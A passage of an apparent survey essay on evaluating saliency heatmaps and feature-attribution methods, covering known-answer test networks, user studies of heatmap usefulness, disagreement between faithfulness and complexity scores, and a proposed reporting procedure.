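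Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built many such cases in *XAI-Units*, a software package named after the small "unit tests" that programmers write for individual functions. For most of its tests on tables of numbers, the team set the network's weights by hand so they knew exactly what it computed. One network adds up weighted inputs, and in another, one input can cancel the effect of a second. The package measures the errors of attribution methods, but researchers could use the same correct answers to test scores.

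Every method was exact or nearly exact on the weighted sums. Cancellation was harder, and integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a version of SHAP that samples many combinations of inputs. The team suggests that cancellation pushes gradients inside the network to zero, so neither input gets credit.

They also found a fault in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. Its version of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, had an average error of 62.9 on a network with some irrelevant inputs. When the team followed the procedure in the original DeepLIFT paper, the error fell to zero. Known answers are particularly useful for finding such faults because researchers can use them to tell a bad result from a difficult network.

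Results from hand-built networks don't necessarily carry over to trained ones. On the cancellation task, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 with the hand-built network but only 0.060 with ordinary networks that Lee and colleagues trained. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish.

Their image tests use shapes or dinosaurs pasted onto textured backgrounds, and a network trained to recognise the object. When every object appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods applied to a convolutional network placed about 95% of their attribution inside the object. When some objects usually appeared on particular backgrounds, the figure fell to 50–53%, which is reasonable because the network had probably learned to use the background.

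For a vision transformer, the figure was only 68% to 71% even with balanced backgrounds. The team suggests that transformers have less built-in tendency to focus on local patterns. The attribution methods might also work less well on transformers. We can't tell from the correct answer which explanation is right, because it describes what the network *should* use, and nobody set these networks' weights by hand to make sure they use it.

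Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made artificial cell images, each with a correct heatmap. The heatmaps give a value of 0.9 to features that distinguish one class from another and 0.4 to the rest of the cell. They are better than an outline, which gives the whole object the same value, but the team acknowledges that choosing the features depends on human judgement.

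For example, a plain round cell has the same border as a round cell with a bar across it, so the missing bar distinguishes the two classes. But the "correct" heatmap gives 0.9 to the plain cell's border and only 0.4 to its empty middle. A faithful heatmap could highlight the middle, just as one could highlight the gaps in the handwritten 3, and would get a lower score for it.

Even for a hand-built network, the correct values depend on the choice of baseline, though having known answers makes that dependence explicit. Lee and colleagues derived their correct values by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero. In the two-pixel example, using mid-grey instead would change the correct values from 1.2 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.4, making the second pixel the more important one.

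Tomsett and colleagues first generated images with known correct heatmaps, but this forced them to use very simple models, and the results gave little indication of what happened with more complex ones.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses a design that comes closer to ordinary networks. Each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and the researchers train one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. To test a score, one could draw two heatmaps, one highlighting each object. A score that measures faithfulness should rate the digit heatmap as better for the first network and the shape heatmap as better for the second. A researcher can check that each network ignores the other object by swapping that object and seeing whether the output changes. File size, entropy, the Gini index and MST-C all fail this test because they don't use the network.

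## Checking scores against human readers

Networks with known answers can show whether a score tracks faithfulness, but not whether simpler heatmaps are easier for people to read, which is the idea behind file size, entropy, the Gini index and MST-C. Testing that idea requires showing heatmaps to people.

### Preference, reading ease and task success

User studies of heatmaps can measure preference, reading ease or task success. Preference is whether people like or trust a heatmap. Reading ease is how quickly and accurately they can tell what it highlights. Task success is how much it helps them do something, such as predict the model's output.

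*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a dog to explain the label "cat". The heatmap is easy to read, but most people would rate it poorly as an explanation. It might still help them predict that the model will label the next dog a cat too.

The complexity scores are meant to reflect how easy a heatmap is to read, which is fairly simple to test objectively. A researcher can outline two regions of a heatmap, ask people which one holds more importance and check their answers against the heatmap's values. This works even if the heatmap is wrong about the model. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023) comes close to such a test by asking people whether a heatmap aligns with an object in the photograph. Their perception depended on both the heatmap and how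 it was displayed, so a comparison of heatmaps should keep the display the same.

A fair test would change a heatmap's complexity and as little else as possible. For example, one group could see an all-positive heatmap and another the same heatmap with every value squared, which generally lowers the entropy without affecting the pixel-flipping score. If the second group answers faster and just as accurately, that would support the claim. A similar test for file size could add faint speckle to the least important areas.

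Collecting several kinds of measure on the same heatmaps also helps. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME using mathematical scores and the opinions and performance of 166 participants. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. Comparing three methods can reveal that the measures disagree, but three is too few to estimate a correlation between them.

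### JPEG size and predicting the model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) contains the most direct comparison of file size with task success. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They completed this cycle three times. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because a heatmap could otherwise reveal the answer without helping participants understand how the model works.

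The team collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed 723 who passed its screening, about 30 per group on each of three tasks. In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart, and the third used red foxes and kit foxes, which the model often confused. The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement:

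| Heatmap shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the model's output correctly 82% of the time, compared with 62% for those without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues then compared the heatmaps' usefulness with their size as JPEG files. The correlation was strong for huskies and wolves, where the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. The result was inconclusive for leaves, and the fox task could not test the correlation because no method helped. The team describes the overall link between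 file size and usefulness as weak.

Even the strong result can be explained without reading ease. The husky model relied on snow and grass, which cover broad areas, and the team suggests that coarse methods suit coarse evidence. The leaf model seemed to use veins or leaf edges, and Grad-CAM and occlusion lost their lead on that task. Smaller files may therefore have correlated with usefulness because the evidence covered a broad area. Each task also had only six methods, and a correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

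On the leaf task, people using Grad-CAM took 155 seconds on average, compared with 213 for gradient sensitivity and 269 for SmoothGrad, but they predicted the model's output no better. If time reflects reading ease at all, the easiest heatmaps to read were not the most useful. The team found no general link between time and usefulness.

Faithfulness scores predicted usefulness no better than file size did. Usefulness was weakly and possibly negatively related to the deletion score, and the insertion test and a third faithfulness score were no more predictive. This might mean that faithful heatmaps don't help people, but the scores may also measure faithfulness poorly, since the ranking under deletion depends heavily on which pixels replace the deleted ones.

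Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show *where* the evidence is but not *what* it is. Highlighting an ear doesn't show whether the model uses its shape or its size. In support, they found that the highlighted regions of the two fox species looked more alike than those of the other pairs, according to a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. But this similarity doesn't fully predict when heatmaps fail. Integrated gradients helped people with the leaves even though its highlighted regions there were more alike (0.41) than those of most methods on the foxes (about 0.38).

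Two 2026 studies, one by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues and the other by Zhang and colleagues, also reported file size alongside human results, but neither isolated the effect of complexity on how people read a heatmap.

### Deciding whether to believe the classifier

A heatmap might also help people decide whether to accept a model's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested this with 320 lay participants in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021). Participants saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small region that maximises the classifier's confidence. Others also saw the three most similar training images with the same label, or a heatmap from a network that finds the most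 eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier.

One experiment used ImageNet photographs of all kinds and the other used dog breeds. A third of the images in each were ones the classifier got right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial examples that it got wrong. The average accuracy of the participants was:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
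|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmap that ignores the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. On this task, Grad-CAM may mostly have shown people where the main object was, which they can usually see for themselves. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68%, and the six who used similar training images averaged 77%, though both groups were very small.

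The automatic scores in this study measured how well a heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object. Their correlation with participants' accuracy was at most 0.22, and for three of the four combinations of method and dataset it was between −0.12 and 0.07. The calculation used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so we can't tell from it whether heatmaps with good scores help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

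Nguyen and colleagues didn't test file size or sparsity, but they dropped gradient sensitivity, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. That is modest evidence that extreme clutter makes heatmaps less useful. It also means that the main study contained few heatmaps that a complexity score would have rated poorly.

### People in place of the model

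Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, ran something close to an insertion test on people. They ranked the pixels in ten photographs of happy or angry faces with gradient sensitivity, LRP and guided backpropagation. Each of 62 participants saw the top 5% of a face's pixels, then more in steps up to 60%, and named the emotion or answered "I don't know". The researchers also gave the same masked faces to an emotion classifier.

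In the participants' results, guided backpropagation ranked first, LRP second and gradient sensitivity last. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible and disappeared above 45%. The classifier's results showed no consistent order, and at some levels gradient sensitivity ranked first. The full title says that the two kinds of measure "are not correlated", but the paper compares rankings of three methods and doesn't report a correlation coefficient.

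This study tests pixels rather than heatmaps, as if Bob, in the story of Alice and Bob, looked at the pixels himself instead of running the classifier. People will do well if the method keeps the outlines of the eyes and mouth, whether or not the classifier uses them, so an edge detector might have done well too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* makes a similar comparison with edge detection when it warns against judging heatmaps by eye alone. The study shows that people and classifiers can need different pixels, but it doesn't show which heatmap is more legible or faithful.

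### Sparsity and 633,000 ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues compared sparsity directly with people's opinions of heatmaps. They had 24 trained annotators rate explanations from 20 methods on a five-point scale. Fourteen of the methods produced heatmaps, and the others explained predictions through named concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Five annotators answered six questions about each of roughly 21,100 explanations, giving 633,000 ratings.

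One question asked whether the explanation was easy to understand, which is a self-report of reading ease. Another asked whether it matched how the annotator would explain the label, which is closer to preference. These are the correlations between the ratings of heatmaps and four automatic scores:

| Automatic score | Matches my own explanation | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | −0.137 | −0.080 |
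| Faithfulness, ROAD replacement | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Faithfulness, black replacement | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| Change in the heatmap under slight noise | −0.262 | −0.164 |

The Gini index, which measures sparsity, has a slightly negative correlation with the ratings, so people did not find sparser heatmaps easier to understand. Sparsity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. With so many ratings, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, so its size matters more than its p-value. Stability under noise predicted the ratings better than sparsity or faithfulness did, but still poorly.

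This result counts against sparsity more than against file size. A large soft blob has a low Gini index but can make a small JPEG file, and the annotators seem to have liked large highlighted areas. In an analysis with 15 of the annotators, the entropy of the heatmap correlated somewhat with the ratings, but so did the sum of its values. Entropy may therefore have tracked how much of the image was highlighted rather than how cluttered the heatmap looked.

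All the annotators were based in India and aged 19 to 37. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with people's cultural background, so another group might answer differently. It is also unclear how many explanations each annotator rated. The paper says 147, but the total works out to about 4,400 each.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a network to predict the ratings from the photograph, the heatmap drawn over it and the predicted label. On new images and new methods, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the ratings for "matches my own explanation" but only 0.25 for "easy to understand". A single annotator's ratings had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 with the most common answer, though these figures are inflated because that answer includes the annotator's own vote. If a network trained on thousands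 of examples predicts ratings for ease this poorly, a byte count seems unlikely to do much better across such a mixed set of explanations.

### Legibility as a precondition

A defender of complexity scores can reply that most of these studies hold the scores to too high a standard. Mesgari and colleagues describe legibility as a precursor of understanding, drawing on CUE, a model from *See What I Mean?* of the mental steps involved in understanding an explanation. On this view, people have to make out what a heatmap highlights before they can learn from it, but they may still learn nothing. A legible heatmap can fail because it is unfaithful, or because the location of the evidence isn't enough to tell two foxes apart.

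The husky task offers some support for the idea that a heatmap must be legible to be useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradient sensitivity broke up a broad patch of background into scattered dots, so people couldn't tell that the model was using the whole patch. SmoothGrad, which averages away much of that noise, raised the usefulness score from 1.06 to 1.20. If legibility is a precondition, it would also correlate only weakly with usefulness overall, because extra legibility stops helping once people can read the heatmap.

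The reply explains why file size might not predict task success, but it doesn't explain the near-zero correlation between sparsity and ratings of ease, since those ratings are about legibility itself. And if legibility needn't lead to success, as the reply claims, a small file is no evidence that a heatmap will help anybody.

### Clear but wrong

The opposite worry is that a heatmap which is easy to read but unfaithful does more harm than a cluttered one, which a confused reader may at least ignore. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the danger as confirmation bias, in which people see a heatmap highlight the object they would have used and conclude that the network used it too. With the watermark classifier, a tidy heatmap centred on the horse would suggest that the model had recognised the animal when it was relying on the copyright notice. Dembinsky and colleagues add that when a heatmap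 looks odd, people can't tell whether the model or the explanation has gone wrong.

The experimental evidence for harm is mixed. In the prediction study, the control heatmaps marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model, and people who saw them did slightly worse than people who saw none on two of the three tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation. This is a slight overstatement, because the control group did slightly better than the group without heatmaps on the leaves, and Grad-CAM scored lower than the control on the foxes. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, repeats the finding, but its source is the same experiment. The review also reports that heatmaps, unlike confidence scores, did not help people adjust their agreement with a model to its level of confidence.

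Nguyen and colleagues found that visual explanations tended to make people accept the classifier's wrong answers on adversarial photographs of dogs. The heatmaps often covered a broad part of the dog's body, which was easy to see but didn't isolate a feature that distinguishes one breed from another. Yet in the overall results for dog breeds, the heatmap made without using the classifier did no measurable harm.

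Optimising for approval carries a clearer risk. Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE to favour heatmaps with high predicted ratings. When the ratings were the only goal, the heatmaps highlighted spurious areas and left out relevant ones. Using the predicted ratings only to choose among existing heatmaps for each image was safer. The chosen heatmaps had an average faithfulness score of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods, though both figures are close to zero.

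None of these experiments varied legibility and faithfulness separately, so they can't show whether a clear but unfaithful heatmap misleads people more than a cluttered, unfaithful one. Testing that would take four groups of people doing the same prediction task, each with a different heatmap: clear and faithful, cluttered and faithful, clear and unfaithful, or cluttered and unfaithful.

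## Deciding between scores that disagree

Few networks have a known correct explanation to check a heatmap against, and the user studies found no automatic score that reliably predicts whether a heatmap will help people. Researchers who compare attribution methods therefore often compute several scores, which can rank the methods differently.

### How much the scores disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark for finding out how much the choice of score matters. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 scores. Eleven of the scores aim to measure faithfulness, three measure complexity, and six measure robustness, which is how little a heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. The benchmark uses images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three types of network for each. Some methods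 work only on some networks, which left 7,560 combinations of method, score, network and dataset. Scoring 50 inputs per combination gave 378,000 values.

The team measured agreement by testing whether a method's ranks across all the scores for one criterion, such as faithfulness, varied less than random ranks would. On images, occlusion, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients) passed this test in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass in about 10%, because the test used a 10% significance level. Agreement was much more common for three versions of SHAP, although for one of them, KernelSHAP, the faithfulness scores mostly agreed on a low rank.

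These are some of the faithfulness ranks for images, where 1 is the best and 17 the worst:

| Method | Pixel-flipping | Insertion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP for transformers | 1 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, and DeepLIFT SHAP does something similar for DeepLIFT. A method scores well on sufficiency if inputs with similar heatmaps get the same predicted label. LRP ranked first on sufficiency but 11th or lower on the other ten faithfulness scores. The transformer version of LRP, which combines it with the network's attention weights, ranked first on pixel-flipping and last on sufficiency.

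The three complexity scores agreed almost completely on images, but scores can agree because they share a weakness. These three ranked integrated gradients third simplest of the 17 methods and Grad-CAM only about 12th, which is the opposite of MST-C's order and of how the heatmaps look. Klein and colleagues suspect that this is because all three ignore position.

*DocXEval* followed in October 2026 with a similar study of models that read documents. It covers 13 attribution methods, 17 scores, eight datasets and four models, and it reports rank correlations between pairs of scores:

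| Score | Correlation with others of its kind |
|---|---|
| AOPC, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and two other faithfulness scores | Strong among these five |
| Sensitivity-N (faithfulness) | About 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Infidelity and monotonicity (faithfulness) | None |
| Entropy, sparseness and a third map-only score (complexity) | 0.54 to 0.66 among these three |
| Effective complexity, calculated by running the model | Very weak or none |

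Two scores with a correlation of 0.6 rank a random pair of methods in the same order roughly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. So even the map-only complexity scores would often disagree about which of two methods is simpler.

The strong agreement among five faithfulness scores is encouraging, but may partly come from the set-up. All five replace words and image patches with the same values, and the attribution methods that need replacement values use these too. Infidelity, which adds noise instead, doesn't correlate with them. Occlusion ranked best for faithfulness overall, as one would expect if sharing replacement values helps. But raw attention also ranked near the top without using replacement values, so shared values can't be the whole explanation.

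Some of the disagreement is also less serious than it looks, because two scores can easily rank nearly tied methods differently. *DocXEval* found that many differences between methods were not statistically significant. Monotonicity failed because it can only be 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 since the slightest noise in the model's response fails the test.

### Three definitions of faithfulness in conflict

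Some disagreements would remain even with perfect measurement. Shanklin and colleagues call two versions of faithfulness *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they put two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They show this for three versions:

- **Infidelity** treats the heatmap's values as predictions. It changes the input by a random amount *I* and compares the predicted drop in the model's score with the real one. Lower is better.
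- **Sufficiency** keeps only a set *R* of top-ranked features and measures how far the score drops. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** removes *R* and measures how far the score drops. Higher is better.

If $a_i$ is the heatmap's value for feature *i*, $x_R$ is the input with only *R* kept and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input with *R* removed, then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(\sum_i a_i I_i - \big[f(x) - f(x-I)\big]\Big)^2\right]$$

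$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

This version of sufficiency is different from the one in LATEC, although they share a name.

The proof uses a model with four features, where removing a feature sets it to zero. These are the model's scores for some of the possible inputs:

| Features kept | Model's score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
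| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

Suppose heatmap P ranks features 2 and 3 highest, and heatmap Q ranks features 3 and 4 highest. Keeping only the top two features lowers the score by 13 for P and by 14 for Q, so P is better on sufficiency. Removing the top two features lowers the score by 15 for P and by 19 for Q, so Q is better on comprehensiveness. The photograph of two dogs showed the same kind of conflict between keeping and removing pixels.

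A third heatmap gives the features the values 12, 3, 2 and 1. These are exactly the drops in the model's score when each feature is removed on its own, so the heatmap's infidelity for single removals is zero, the best possible. But keeping only its top two, features 1 and 2, leaves a score of 1 out of 20, which is the worst sufficiency of the three heatmaps.

One such example proves that the definitions aren't equivalent, but it doesn't show how often they conflict on real heatmaps. More careful measurement can't remove the conflict, since every number in the example is exact. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that a heatmap has no definite meaning. It could mean that the prediction depends on the bright pixels, that the bright pixels are enough for the prediction, or that the values predict what will happen when pixels change. An evaluator has to choose one of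 these meanings before checking whether the heatmap is accurate.

### Noise against class detail

Scores can also disagree because they respond differently to a trade-off. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) studied one between *stability* (little noise in the heatmap) and *target sensitivity* (different heatmaps for different classes).

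For one image, the team makes a heatmap for each class, scales it so that its values add up to 1, and puts these heatmaps side by side as the columns of a matrix. The matrix has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly it amplifies different patterns in the output. A large $\sigma_1$ allows noise to grow, so stability is $1/\sigma_1$. If all the singular values after $\sigma_1$ are zero, the heatmaps for all classes have the same pattern. The team therefore measures target sensitivity by $\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$ and multiplies the two quantities to get a combined score:

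$$\text{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

An invented example with two pixels and two classes shows how this works:

| Heatmaps for the two classes | Stability | Target sensitivity | SSM | Entropy of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) for both | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| (3, −2) and (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 | 0.67 |

The heatmaps in the second row are stable but identical, and those in the third differ but contain large values that mostly cancel out. SSM is highest for the first row, which has neither problem.

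The team compared SSM with pixel-flipping and entropy on 100 images from each of two collections. LRP has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive evidence. Raising it makes the heatmaps smoother but less specific to a class. SmoothGrad has a similar setting for the amount of noise it averages over. Each score preferred the following settings:

| Score | LRP on ImageNet | LRP on MNIST | SmoothGrad on ImageNet |
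|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

On ImageNet, a γ of 0.30 was the best setting by both pixel-flipping and entropy, though the team describes it as stable but low in target sensitivity. One likely reason is that both scores are based on the heatmap for a single class, so neither directly measures whether another class would get a similar heatmap.

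Maeß and colleagues nevertheless call entropy a fairly holistic measure, because noise and excessive smoothing both spread importance over many pixels, as in the last two rows of the invented example. But entropy did not reflect the obvious noise in SmoothGrad heatmaps with little smoothing. A few extreme pixels held most of the total importance, so the noise elsewhere hardly affected the score.

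SSM can't resolve the disagreement either. It uses heatmaps for every class but never tests them by changing the input, so it can't show that any of them is faithful. If the two heatmaps in the first row of the example were swapped, both would be wrong, but the singular values, and therefore SSM, would stay the same.

### Is a single score impossible?

Several theorems seem to support the stronger claim that no single score can work. In 2022, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that eight common attribution methods, including gradient sensitivity, occlusion and integrated gradients, all amount to fitting a simple linear model to the network around one input. The methods differ in how they measure the error and in the *neighbourhood*, which is the set of altered inputs on which the simple model should match the network. In a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations, they proved that if no simple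 model matches the network everywhere, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another.

For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x*² has a gradient of 2 at *x* = 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives this input a value of 1, which corresponds to a straight line with a slope of 1.

| Change in the input | True change in output | Predicted with slope 2 | Predicted with slope 1 |
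|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.9 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| From 1 to 0 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

The gradient is more accurate for the small change, and integrated gradients is more accurate for removing the input completely.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

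The theorem is about using a heatmap to infer how a small change in a feature affects the output, such as whether the output rises or falls. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a complete and linear method can't guarantee a better result than random guessing. For example, the one-input models *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² both equal 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so any complete method gives the input a value of 1 in both cases. The attributions are identical even though a small increase in *x* from 1 raises *f* and lowers *g*.

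The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the plain gradient still works for infinitesimally small changes. They measure success in the worst case over all models of a given kind, but they also report failures on average over models, including in tests on eight datasets.

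*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about strongly correlated features. Two equally accurate models can rely on different features when those features are strongly correlated. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so no ranking that orders every pair of features can be both faithful and stable across models. The proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

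All three results are about attribution methods, so they don't directly apply to scores. For instance, infidelity with a fixed set of changes gives every heatmap a well-defined number even if no heatmap can reach zero. To apply the no-free-lunch theorem to scores, we can treat the prediction error in each neighbourhood as a separate score. In the example with *x*², a score based on small changes ranks the gradient first and a score based on complete removal ranks integrated gradients first, so no single ranking can agree with both.

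Therefore, no score can agree with every reasonable definition of faithfulness, though one may still be good for a single, clearly stated purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely, then testing it directly by running the model many times. For the watermark classifier, that could mean replacing the watermark in many plausible ways and recording the change in the "horse" score.

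### What happens when a score becomes a target

Samek and Müller warned in 2019 that somebody could design an attribution method to optimise the pixel-flipping score directly. The same objection applies to any fixed score, even a good one.

Using several scores makes it harder to train a method to score well without being faithful, but doesn't prevent it, because a weighted sum of scores is also a fixed score. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, which trains an explainer on a combination of ten faithfulness metrics. If a method has been trained on all ten, good results on them are weak evidence that it is faithful in general.

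This objection is about competition more than measurement, so it matters little to a team that chooses a score after the attribution methods are final. Organisers of a public leaderboard could guard against the problem by keeping one score, or at least its replacement values, secret until all entries are in.

### The case for one number

A single number also has advantages. An engineer usually has to choose one attribution method, and 20 separate rankings may not identify a single best one. Reporting many scores can also make cherry-picking easier. In LATEC's results for images, at least six of the 17 methods come first on one of the 11 faithfulness scores, so the inventors of any of the six could have published a winning result. Announcing a single score in advance would prevent this.

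Klein and colleagues propose combining scores by averaging ranks. For each score, they take each method's median result on every network and dataset, average these medians and rank the methods. They then average each method's ranks over the scores and report the standard deviation of the ranks to show how much the scores disagree. Ranks can be averaged even when the scores have different units, and one extreme value can't dominate the result. The rankings also changed little between datasets and networks of the same kind, which a leaderboard needs to be useful.

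But averaging ranks doesn't avoid the choice of weights. LATEC has 11 faithfulness scores and only three complexity scores, so an average over all 20 gives faithfulness almost four times as much weight. The published ranks for images give three different winners under three simple rules:

- Averaging only the faithfulness and robustness scores puts expected gradients first, with a mean rank of about 5.
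- Averaging all 20 scores puts DeepLIFT SHAP first, with 6.0.
- Averaging within each of the three criteria and then giving the criteria equal weight puts DeepLIFT first, with 6.3.

Expected gradients falls to about 9 under the last rule because it ranks worst on all three complexity scores. Klein and colleagues distrust those scores and recommend expected gradients as a starting point. Their recommendation is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which scores matter.

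Average ranks can also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method A beats method B on two scores and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If the comparison also includes two poor methods that come last on the first two scores but fall between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, and B's become 2, 2 and 1. B then has the better average rank, 1.67 against 2.00, although neither method's scores have changed.

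It is better to base a single score on the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of US lenders, who must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based method, which divides joint effects equally, assigns 2 to each of the first two factors. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the first two factors would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones.

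If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their chances, this counts against the Shapley ranking. But a ranking based on changing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both, changing only one makes no difference, so both would score zero. Stating a purpose therefore narrows the choice of score but doesn't always settle it.

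### Why eye fixations are easier to score

Researchers who predict where people look in photographs had a similar problem. Their models also produce heatmaps, and their scores also ranked the models inconsistently. In 2015, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge found a way to put the models on a common scale. They turned each heatmap into a probability distribution over fixations, the points where people's eyes come to rest. They then measured how much better it predicted recorded fixations than a baseline that knows only that people tend to look at the centre:

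$$\text{information gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p_{\text{model}}(z_i) - \log_2 p_{\text{centre}}(z_i)\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is the location of the *i*-th of *N* fixations. If a model makes the observed locations four times as probable as the baseline does, it gains 2 bits per fixation. After the team adjusted all the models for blur and centre bias in the same way, the older scores ranked them in almost the same order. The best model captured only about a third of the explainable information, a total the team estimated from how well other people's fixations predict one person's.

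This worked because fixations can be observed. The pixels' shares in an attribution heatmap could also serve as probabilities, but there are no recorded "importance events" to compare them with. The model's response to a changed image can be observed, but only after someone chooses which pixels to change and what to replace them with, and the scores differ in these choices.

Heatmap scores could adopt this approach's centre baseline and report the improvement over a central blob. A plain central blob, which did well on the crop score, would then earn almost nothing. The upper limit is harder to copy, because finding the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's output is infeasible in general.

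### A reporting procedure

Sarpong and Commey published a checklist in July 2026 for studies that use attribution methods. Its ten items cover the question, the method and the evidence, including at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The checklist doesn't explain how to weigh scores against each other, so the following procedure adds that step:

1. State what the explanation is for, which model and output it explains, and what counts as a feature. Describe any smoothing, clipping or removal of signs before display.
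2. State the replacement values, the number of samples or integration steps, and the random seeds.
3. Randomise the network's weights and check that the heatmaps change.
4. Report faithfulness, stability and legibility separately, with their margins of error and the result for a central blob.
5. Choose any minimum scores and weights before seeing the results, and show how far the weights can move before the winner changes.
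6. Repeat the comparison with different replacement values, and list the known weaknesses that apply.

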